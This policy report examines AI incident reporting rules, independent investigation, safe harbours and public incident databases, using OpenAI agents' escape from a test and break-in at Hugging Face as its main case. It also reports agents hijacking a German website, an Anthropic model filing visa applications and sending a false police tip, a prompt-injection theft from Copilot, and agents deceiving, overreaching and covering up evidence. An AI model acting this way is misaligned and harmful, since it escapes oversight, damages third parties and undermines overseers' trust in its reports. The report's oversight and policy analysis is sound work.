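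On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but she did not name the companies. The Commission had earlier declined to say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30 or more recipients, according to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. The October stories may therefore describe either the letters of August 24 or a later set.

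In either case, a request for information is a way to obtain documents and answers. It is not a formal proceeding against a company and contains no finding that anyone broke the law. The AI Office could then test a model itself, and it could impose a fine if it found a violation. The European Commission has said that informal technical discussions with companies are its first choice for checking compliance, so a written request already goes further than its usual approach.

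In its requests, the AI Office can still ask about OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the early warnings, which OpenAI had excluded from the METR investigation. The answers will mostly be confidential, though, so the public may learn little from them.

### Slower discoveries

OpenAI's ten days from break-in to disclosure look quick beside some of the year's other incidents.

At least four months passed between the first of the Anthropic model's 20 visa applications, in May, and the company's public account in October. The practice form's failure to load explains the first batch, but not the second, in August. Either nobody at Anthropic had noticed the May applications by August, or somebody had and the fix did not work. If nobody had noticed, even a strict deadline for reporting the incident would not have started to run before the second batch.

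Anthropic did not detect the July incident until late September, at least seven weeks after it occurred. If a 72-hour reporting deadline had applied and Anthropic had used all of it, reporting would have added about 6% to a seven-week delay.

OpenAI's delay was longer. Agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public didn't learn of OpenAI's connection to the hijacking until Reuters reported it in September, according to Mission Local. By then, OpenAI had published two detailed accounts of the Hugging Face incident. Disclosure more than three months after an incident is slow, and it is worse when it depends on a journalist, because nobody can plan for that.

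Three further cases are a reminder that one date for "notice" can hide a lot:

- **Australia's Medicare statistics portal.** Bot Mutiny's list of OpenAI incidents includes agents' access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A statistics site gets many automated visits. Its operator might see nothing strange in one more, and would then depend on the developer to detect the problem. The first interval is entirely in the developer's hands.
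- **Google's Gemini and three companies.** When an incident involves three outside companies, the developer has three notices to send. If it reached one company in a day and another in a month, an account that gave only the first date would flatter it. A regulator should ask for the date of each notice.
- **The false tip to Philadelphia police.** A tip from an Anthropic model reached the police without their having to detect an intrusion. But an officer can read a tip on the day it arrives without knowing that it is false or that a model wrote it. The interval between detection and notice matters most in a case like this, because a false tip can send officers to somebody's door. Publication can wait a few days, but the call to the police cannot.

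In each of these cases, the recipient of an agent's action sees only the part that reaches it. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, caught the intruders itself. A visa office or a police department is much less likely to work out what happened, so slow detection by the developer does more harm there.

### What voluntary disclosure produced

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still needed to know about the Hugging Face incident. They asked how OpenAI had detected it and how long that took, whether similar events had happened before, how soon OpenAI told those affected, what instructions the agents had received, and which safeguards were off. By August 26, OpenAI and the outside investigators had answered most of these questions, although the answers about OpenAI's own conduct came from OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI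 attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

If the incident had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI could have complied by filing the state's short form, which the public would have had no right to read. OpenAI voluntarily told the public far more than the law would have required it to tell the government, although the full account came 36 days after the first disclosure.

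This is an argument for requiring more from companies in mandatory reports. It doesn't show that voluntary disclosure is enough. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose this incident, because Hugging Face had already published its side and held evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server. The German website case is a better test of voluntary disclosure because no victim had come forward with evidence, and OpenAI did less well there.

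Companies that disclose incidents voluntarily also face more trouble. After OpenAI's account appeared, the company faced a state hearing, an attorney general's investigation, demands from members of Congress and questions from Brussels. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents, and Gemini has had incidents too. Given how the companies that disclosed in July were treated compared with those that did not, an executive would have had a fairly good reason to delay disclosure.

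OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. No reporting law required this change, which is the one most likely to shorten the next delay. If the staff on call had followed a rule like this on June 27, they would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. For now the rule is OpenAI's own, and the company can relax it without telling anyone. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

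## Investigating incidents and protecting those who report them

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. But as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out, EU rules don't require an independent investigation after such a report or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A company can therefore report an incident on time without anyone outside the company learning why it happened.

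### From a report to a fix

The invented agent in the checklist example left its practice network on a Saturday night and copied records from a hospital's appointment system. Suppose the developer has stopped it and notified the authorities.

The developer first has to preserve the evidence. The federal practices already recommend complete logs that the agent cannot change. Investigators also need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the settings of the practice network and a record of which safeguards were on. If the developer deletes that version of the model, nobody can rerun it to see whether it would do the same thing. METR argues that developers should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

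Investigators then reconstruct the events, ideally from both sides of the break-in. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is about five a minute, so investigators have to decide early which actions matter.

The next step is to find the root cause. In the invented case, the trigger might be a badly configured gateway, which the developer could fix in an hour without learning why the agent looked for a way out. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether the planned fix would address the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which testers extracted a user's sensitive data from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent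 by emailing it malicious instructions. Blocking that email would remove the trigger, but the agent could still mistake text in another email for instructions.

Suppose the investigators find that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks by any route. The developer changes the training and then has to verify the fix. If the old model escaped in 1 of every 50 runs, a new model that was no safer would have a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without escaping, and about a 5% chance of completing 150. Someone outside the team that made the change should run the test.

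The last step is to tell other developers, who may have trained their agents the same way. Aviation built a system for this after a crash that a warning might have prevented.

### How aviation does it

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

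The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted to collect reports of such near misses. It recognised that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that could punish them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it paid NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

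A pilot who has flown below an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. NASA's analysts can use the strip to call the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy, and remove anything else in the report that could identify the pilot. If the hazard needs attention, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.

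FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what the pilot gets in return. The FAA will not use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record a finding, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
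- The pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in the whole of 2023, according to NASA. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, since pilots have a personal reason to file.

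NASA runs a similar system for close calls on trains, but having a trusted operator was not enough to persuade most railway companies to join. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because accidents may reveal faults in the department's own work. In the TWA crash, for example, the FAA would have been investigating its own staff, since it belongs to that department and employs the air traffic controllers.

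The NTSB has only about 400 employees and relies on experts from the airlines and manufacturers involved. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, these companies may not send lawyers. Their experts help gather and check the facts but take no part in the analysis. The companies can propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes. The NTSB tries to finish investigations within 12 to 24 months, according to its page *The Investigative Process*.

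The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it says recipients have implemented 82% of the roughly 12,700 it has closed. It has issued about 15,500, so even if recipients had implemented none of the open ones, the share would be 67% of the total.

### What hospitals miss

Hospitals also have incident reporting systems, and staff often leave incidents out of them. Inspectors from the US health department identified harm among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, then asked the hospitals what they had recorded. The hospitals had missed half of the harm events, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

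Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 harm events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and that inspectors could not tell whether another 16% were there. The hospitals had recorded the other 94. The inspectors had enough information about 48 of these to see what followed. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to an outside body, and they reported five.

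Hospitals most often missed events because staff did not consider them harm. Hospitals were also no better at recording severe events than temporary ones. AI companies that decide for themselves what counts as an incident may likewise miss serious ones.

The inspectors could calculate a miss rate because they had their own list of harm events to compare with the hospitals' records. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, comes closest. According to The Decoder, it includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. But METR relied on access and information from the developers, so its count can't show how many incidents the developers had missed.

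### Two goals, two designs

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing such a system for AI has to make. The first is the system's goal, which can be to learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable for them. The table shows how that choice could affect the other six.

| Design choice | If the goal is learning | If the goal is accountability |
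|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff, users and companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies, victims and the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Mostly safety, with a more private channel for security flaws | Any breach of safety, security or rights that the law covers |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
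| Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary | Mandatory for companies, with penalties for silence |
| Anonymity | Confidential or anonymous | The regulator knows which company it is; outside witnesses may stay anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Analysis and shared lessons | Audits, orders and fines |

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both accountability and learning from incidents, because fining one company can deter others from reporting. The EU is trying to do both, and its AI Office wants root-cause analyses from companies that it might also fine.

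Accountability systems can still prevent harm. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. Exemptions for AI research or testing could leave a similar gap.

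Running several reporting channels can serve both goals. The CSET study *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports that share a minimum set of information. In the fatal triage case, the vendor would have to report the death. A nurse could voluntarily report an earlier near miss, and the man's family could report what they saw in the waiting room. The shared format would let an analyst recognise that all three reports concerned the same model.

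Aviation offers some evidence that extra reporting channels help. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of aircraft collisions with wildlife and added details to another 7% from other sources. However, channels can multiply without coordination. US cybersecurity has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

Citizen reports matter most when no developer is monitoring the model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn what someone else's copy has done, so requiring developers to report incidents would miss these cases.

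### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting rules in US states and the EU. The right-hand column adds the main drawback each would probably have.

| Recommendation | Gap it would close | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make companies report near misses | State laws mostly wait for harm, so an agent stopped just in time may go unreported | Many trivial reports, unless the threshold is clear |
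| 2. Include training, evaluation and internal use | EU and Californian exemptions may cover the tests in which agents escape | Companies reveal unreleased work to officials, who must keep it secret |
| 3. Require independent investigations of serious events | The company decides whether outsiders investigate, and what they may examine | Salaries, computing, and weeks of engineers' time |
| 4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it | Identification systems, less privacy for customers, and little help with agents that hide their origin |
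| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Evidence can disappear before anyone asks for it | Storage, privacy risks and more material for lawsuits |
| 6. Test safe harbours | Companies fear that a candid report will be used against them | Some careless companies may escape a penalty |
| 7. Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | A company can report an incident without repairing the cause or warning others | Officials' time, and a risk of showing attackers where to look |

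The fifth should come first, because investigators cannot recover logs that a company has deleted. The third would probably be inexpensive by the standards of frontier developers. Five investigators earning $300,000 a year each would cost $375,000 in salaries for three months. Even if computing costs doubled or tripled the total, it would be a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

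Near-miss reporting would affect officials' workload the most. It would also be the most useful change, since it could have alerted the state to OpenAI's June warnings before the break-in. GovAI's list would do little about slow detection, though, because it includes no separate duty to monitor agents.

### The case for and against safe harbours

Legal risk discourages candid reports. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

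But a candid report may also be the best evidence that a company was negligent. Suppose a developer leaves its monitors off to save money, and its agent disrupts a hospital, injuring patients. If a prompt report gave the developer complete immunity, the patients would bear the cost of their injuries, and other developers might skip monitoring too and rely on reports to avoid liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one proposed US framework, treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the other duties.

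Aviation avoids much of this problem by protecting what people report more than what they did. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's final reports as evidence, but lawyers can obtain the factual material behind them, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. Under a similar rule for AI, the patients' lawyers could not quote the developer's report in court, but could still use the developer's logs and question its engineers.

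The FAA's conditions would have worked fairly well in the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to an accident than a near miss, so OpenAI would have had no protection for it. The agents' misuse of an internal service, which staff discovered on June 27, might have qualified for the waiver, but OpenAI would have had to report it by July 7, four days before the break-in. The words "should have known" would also prevent a company from gaining time by ignoring its own alerts.

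The requirement of five years without a violation would need to change, because a pilot can easily meet it but a company that runs thousands of agents probably can't. A regulator could instead refuse protection when a company has failed to fix a problem it reported before. Nobody knows how AI developers would respond to any of this, which is a good reason to start with a trial, as GovAI suggests.

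### Employees who speak up

A safe harbour helps only if the company wants to report an incident. If it stays silent and no victim has noticed anything, an employee may be the only person who could tell an outsider.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who found the same problem would have to rely on more general laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

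The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including contractors and former staff. If an employer dismisses someone who reported a breach, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

Both laws give weak protection to people who report near misses. Suppose one of the OpenAI staff on call on June 27 had disagreed with the advice to let the test continue and wanted to tell the state. Agents misusing an internal service might not have broken any law, and it would have been hard to argue that they posed a risk of more than 50 deaths. Legislators could fix this by protecting anyone who reports a near miss in good faith to a designated body. Some reports would be mistaken and others would contain sensitive security details, so the body would need staff who could check them and keep them confidential.

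Wei and Heim note that people fear reprisals even in anonymous reporting systems, and that investigators struggle to follow up reports from people they cannot contact. NASA's returnable strip solves the second problem, because analysts can call the reporter before returning the strip with the reporter's name. The strip would work less well for AI. An unnamed pilot is hard to identify among thousands of flights, but only a few companies run tests with hundreds of hacking agents, so a manager might recognise the test and guess who was on duty.

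### Who should investigate

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | None | Knows its own models best | Can start within hours |
| An evaluator it invites | Whatever the company agrees to | Partial, since it needs access again next time | High, but few people have it | Days or weeks |
| A regulator | Can demand evidence if the law allows | Independent of the company, but its own rules may be at fault | Often limited | Weeks or months |
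| An independent board | Could compel evidence and testimony | Strongest | Would have to recruit or borrow experts | A year or more, if it worked like the NTSB |

The company has to start the investigation, because only it can stop the agent and secure the logs. It should not be the only investigator, since it may have caused the problem. An invited evaluator can help only as far as the company permits, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI.

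A US regulator would currently struggle to do better. The government's evaluation centre, CAISI, depends on voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact", according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government trying to catch up. But the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessments of new models could be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. Government investigations of incidents could have the same advantages.

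Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent investigation agency. This looks like the best long-term arrangement, because METR's staff would then answer to the agency, and a company could not remove awkward questions. The developer's engineers could still explain their systems, as aircraft manufacturers' engineers do, but would not write the conclusions.

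The comparison with aviation has limits. Wei and Heim point out that competition may discourage AI developers from sharing technical details, that AI has almost no labour unions to help run reporting programmes, and that general-purpose AI can cause harm in many industries at once. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also showed an interest in altering their own data, a problem that flight recorders do not pose.

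AI investigators have one advantage over aircraft crash investigators. If they have access to the model, they can run it hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their training data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. That would be expensive for a large model, but it could test a cause directly, which crash investigators can rarely do.

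The pace of aviation investigations is the hardest part of the model to adapt to AI. A 12-month investigation of the Hugging Face incident, started in July 2026, would have produced a report in July 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within the first four of those months. An AI board would need to publish the basic facts within weeks, so that other developers could check their own agents, and finish the root-cause analysis later.

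## Public incident databases and what their counts mean

Official investigations take months, if they happen at all, but anyone can look up past AI incidents in free public databases. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to process news reports. Both have covered the Hugging Face break-in, with very different results.

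### One record with 12 reports

The AI Incident Database separates evidence from events. A "report" is a source, such as a news article. An "incident ID" is the editors' own short account of one event, to which they attach every report about it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe the process:

1. Someone submits a report with its full text, author and date.
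2. An editor checks that it describes a specific event with harm or near harm, and asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.
3. The editor searches for an existing record. A second article, a later lawsuit or a company's response goes into the record of the original event.
4. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and lists the developer, the deployer, the systems involved and whoever suffered the harm.

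The editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, which is why the titles of many entries contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible. The AI Incident Database's editors created a record of the incident the next day, according to an earlier version of that record. They explained in a note that they had inferred the date of the attack, July 11, from Hugging Face's statement that it took place over a weekend. The record, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026), now has 12 reports attached, including both companies' statements, and its notes list later developments up to a technical reconstruction from September 25.

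Human editors also miss details. The record still lists an "unidentified pre-release" model, although OpenAI said on July 28 that it never intended to release the model. The record lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed, even though one attached article reports that the agents also compromised a customer of Modal Labs.

### One attack with ten records

The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor processed these groups in 2025. A small language model discarded groups that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one labelled the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then labelled each article separately, and the monitor kept the most common label. Another model wrote a title, summary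 and tags from three of the articles. The system then compared the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model checked whether any described the same event.

This process can handle about 1,000 AI-related events a day, far more than human editors could read. But the system adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The facts about the Hugging Face attack came out over more than a month, and the monitor has at least ten records that include it, eight of which are in the table.

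| Record | Main subject | Label | Harm types |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, July 21 | The attack | Incident | Economic or property; reputational |
| OECD, July 25 | The attack, and OpenAI's delay in noticing it | Incident | Economic or property; reputational |
| OECD, July 26 | The attack, with the wrong date (July 22) | Incident | Economic or property; reputational |
| OECD, July 28 | The attack and the Modal Labs customer | Incident | Economic or property; reputational |
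| OECD, July 28 | The attack and four other platforms | Incident | Economic or property; reputational; human rights |
| OECD, August 6 | How the agents communicated | Incident | Economic or property; reputational |
| OECD, August 19 | OpenAI's slowdown after the attack | Incident | Other |
| OECD, August 27 | A new mode for OpenAI's Codex agent | Hazard | Economic or property |

The two remaining records combine the attack with other events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covers incidents at Meta and Anthropic, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) also covers the hijacking of the German website.

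Some of the reasoning is also poor. In the first record, the model's rationale for the label is that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. That is a doubtful description of a platform for sharing AI models, and the model didn't include the category in the harm types. The title of the August 27 record attributes a security incident to Codex, but the rationale includes the words "no harm or incident has occurred".

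Ten records barely change the monitor's total, but they would badly distort a count of AI agents that escaped from tests. They also make a company that discloses an incident in stages look worse than one that discloses it all at once or not at all.

### A common form for reports

The OECD has also designed a form for people who know about an incident first-hand. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, AI classification system and product recall portal. It keeps the 10 that appear in at least three of the sources and adds 19 others, for a total of 29. Seven are mandatory, though a country that adopts the form can require more.

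The table shows how Hugging Face could have completed the main fields with what the public knew by the end of August.

| Field | Mandatory | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| Description | Yes | Agents in a hacking test left their test environment, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Direct cause |
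| Submitter | Yes | A Hugging Face employee, as an affected stakeholder |
| Supporting material | Yes | Both companies' accounts and the outside investigators' report |
| Severity | Yes | Incident, or arguably serious incident |
| Harm type | Yes | Economic or property; reputational |
| Date of first known occurrence | No | July 11, 2026 |
| Name of the AI system | No | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype |
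| Developer or deployer | No | OpenAI |
| Interaction of several AI systems | No | Yes, about 700 agents |
| Autonomy | No | High, with no person approving each action |
| Action taken | No | Stopped the intrusion, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |

A valid report can therefore leave out who built the system and when it failed. That is sensible for victims, who may not know. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose agents had attacked it when it first disclosed the break-in. The bigger problem is that none of the 29 fields records when the developer discovered the incident or when it told the victim. A submitter could put both dates under "additional information", but analysts would then struggle to compare delays across thousands of reports.

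### Three other collections

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in 2019 and also relies on editors and media reports. Dixon and Frase say that editors detect, assess, classify, summarise, approve and publish each entry. It had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023. Because it includes controversies and cases involving ordinary algorithms as well as AI incidents, its total isn't comparable with those of the other two databases.

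The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's records by risk and harm, and does not collect incidents itself. The tool misclassifies some incidents. According to an article on the AI Incident Database site, it saves a short justification for every classification so that people can investigate its mistakes.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents, some of them found through access that journalists do not have. METR found 18 while testing models that companies had shared with it, companies told it about two more anonymously, and the other 24 came from public documents. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 incidents. METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or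 erased its logs.

METR's collection can't show how often agents misbehave. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they were the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably has more to do with how much each company publishes than with how its agents behave.

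### Current totals

On December 5, 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. It had listed about 16,358 in mid-July, according to an earlier copy of the OECD page, so the total grew by 20% in under five months. That is about 23 new records a day. (The OECD's description of its method gives the average as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.)

The AI Incident Database is much smaller. It had 547 incidents in September 2023, and its numbering has since passed 1,780 (AI Incident Database, *Chatbot developers*). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2024) lists 46 new incident IDs for August and September 2024, or 23 a month. The rate was about 34 a month from August to October 2025, according to a later roundup by Atherton, and 49 a month from May to July 2026.

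The OECD's total is about 11 times as large partly because it includes hazards. On December 5, the monitor had labelled 11 of its 17 newest entries as hazards. They included a speech by the head of MI6, a warning from an investor in Anthropic, and a $10 million fund to prepare the cryptocurrency industry for AI threats to encryption. Two entries covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

The AI Incident Database classes reports about possible harms as "issues", separate from incidents, when they do not fit its definition of an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of these reports had built up because they did not fit that definition.

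### Why a count can rise when the risk falls

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations in its first year and 30 million in its second. A database lists 50 incidents in the first year and 90 in the second, an increase of 80%. But the rate of listed incidents has fallen from five per million conversations to three.

Now suppose journalists covered one incident in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, because readers had become more interested in AI. Incidents would have fallen by 10%, from 500 to 450, while the database's count rose from 50 to 90. If the editors also began to accept near misses in the second year, some of the 90 would not have been included in the first.

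All three effects could be present in the real databases. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning method with language models in November 2024. It is relabelling older entries, but until it finishes, any difference between counts from before and after that date will partly reflect the change of method. In October 2026, Atherton and McGregor clarified that a campaign, such as a series of fake videos, can have its own record in addition to separate records for the individual events. This could also raise the count.

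Editors' choices affect the counts at least as much. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incident IDs added between May and July 2026. Of the first 119 with a date, only 41 concern events from those three months. The rest are older, including one from 2020. A chart of new IDs therefore shows when editors added the incidents, which may be years after the harm occurred.

At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, which has about one in 5,000 of the world's people. Kosovo also accounts for 14 of the 25 new records on political influence. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election there led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency, and says the search preserved incidents that the international press had mostly ignored. Other small countries may have as many incidents that nobody has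 looked for.

To calculate an incident rate, an analyst needs to divide the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven for robotaxis or urgent patients for a triage model. For AI agents, the best measure would be the number of runs or hours worked, which only the companies running them know.

The OECD instead measures incidents and hazards as a share of all AI events in the news, and says this share has fallen. This is a reasonable measure of media attention, and the OECD now calls its tool a "media discourse monitor". But if incidents doubled while news about product launches and stock prices tripled the total number of AI events, the share would fall by a third.

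### How consistently incidents are classified

Even an accurate total is of limited use if two people would classify the same records differently. Researchers test this by having two coders work separately on the same records. The percentage they agree on can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each coder labels a random 90% of records as incidents and the rest as hazards, they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the coders actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, meaning that they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

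The eight OECD records in the table above provide a small, accidental test of the automated system's consistency. Of all possible pairs of these records, 75% have the same label, but only 36% have exactly the same harm types. These figures overstate the system's inconsistency, because the news articles differed and one record was mainly about OpenAI's response. Still, anyone counting human-rights harms would get a different answer depending on which record they kept.

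The AI Incident Database has detailed human classifications for only some of its records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had been classified under CSET's harm taxonomy when the database held more than 750. A study based on those classifications would leave out over 70% of the incidents. Under another taxonomy, which covers the causes of failures, coders are asked to separate what they know from what they think likely, which is useful when the only evidence is a newspaper article.

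### Incidents that never enter a database

The invented triage death would probably not appear in either database unless the man's family or a journalist connected it to the model. A near miss is even less likely to appear. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, objected that public databases did not track near misses, vulnerabilities or anticipated risks. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, but generally only if something outside the system prevented the outcome. Its editors would usually leave out an event in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An agent caught by its developer's monitor just before reaching the internet would therefore probably not count, even though it would be at least a near miss under US federal guidance.

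Analysts can try to estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by using the overlap between them. Suppose one lists 300 incidents and the other 200, with 60 in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 300, or 20%. If the two are independent, the second should also contain about 20% of all incidents, so its 200 imply a total of about 1,000 (300 × 200 / 60). Together they list 440 different incidents, which leaves about 560 missing from both.

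The assumption of independence fails if both databases rely on the news. An incident that no journalist covered cannot enter either one, so the figure of 1,000 at best estimates how many incidents reached the press. If journalists cover only one incident in five, the real total is 5,000, and the overlap between the databases would not show this.

Famous incidents also distort the estimate. Suppose 50 of the 60 shared incidents were so famous that both databases were certain to include them. That leaves 250 less famous incidents in one database and 150 in the other, with 10 in common, which implies a total of 3,750 less famous incidents (250 × 150 / 10). Adding back the 50 famous ones gives 3,800 incidents in the news, nearly four times the first estimate.

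Poor matching raises the estimate instead. If an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the first calculation would give 1,500. Matches are easy to miss when records give the same attack different titles and dates. The MIT tracker would not work as a second database because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so the two would overlap almost completely.

### What people have used the databases for

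The clearest use so far is in research and policy. Dixon and Frase used the AI Incident Database's figures to argue for official reporting rules, and the OECD drew on the database's fields when designing the common framework. In a 2026 paper on trends, the OECD sorted its monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and identified which were gaining or losing coverage relative to the others. A policymaker could use this to notice a new kind of harm, but should not take declining coverage as evidence that an old one has been solved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR used its incidents as evidence in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

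Using the databases to prevent incidents is harder, because public records rarely explain causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that existing reporting processes leave out information needed to understand incidents involving agents, such as the user's instructions. A developer reading the Hugging Face record would learn that agents had escaped through a flaw in shared software, but would have to follow the links to longer reports to find out why the agents looked for a way out.

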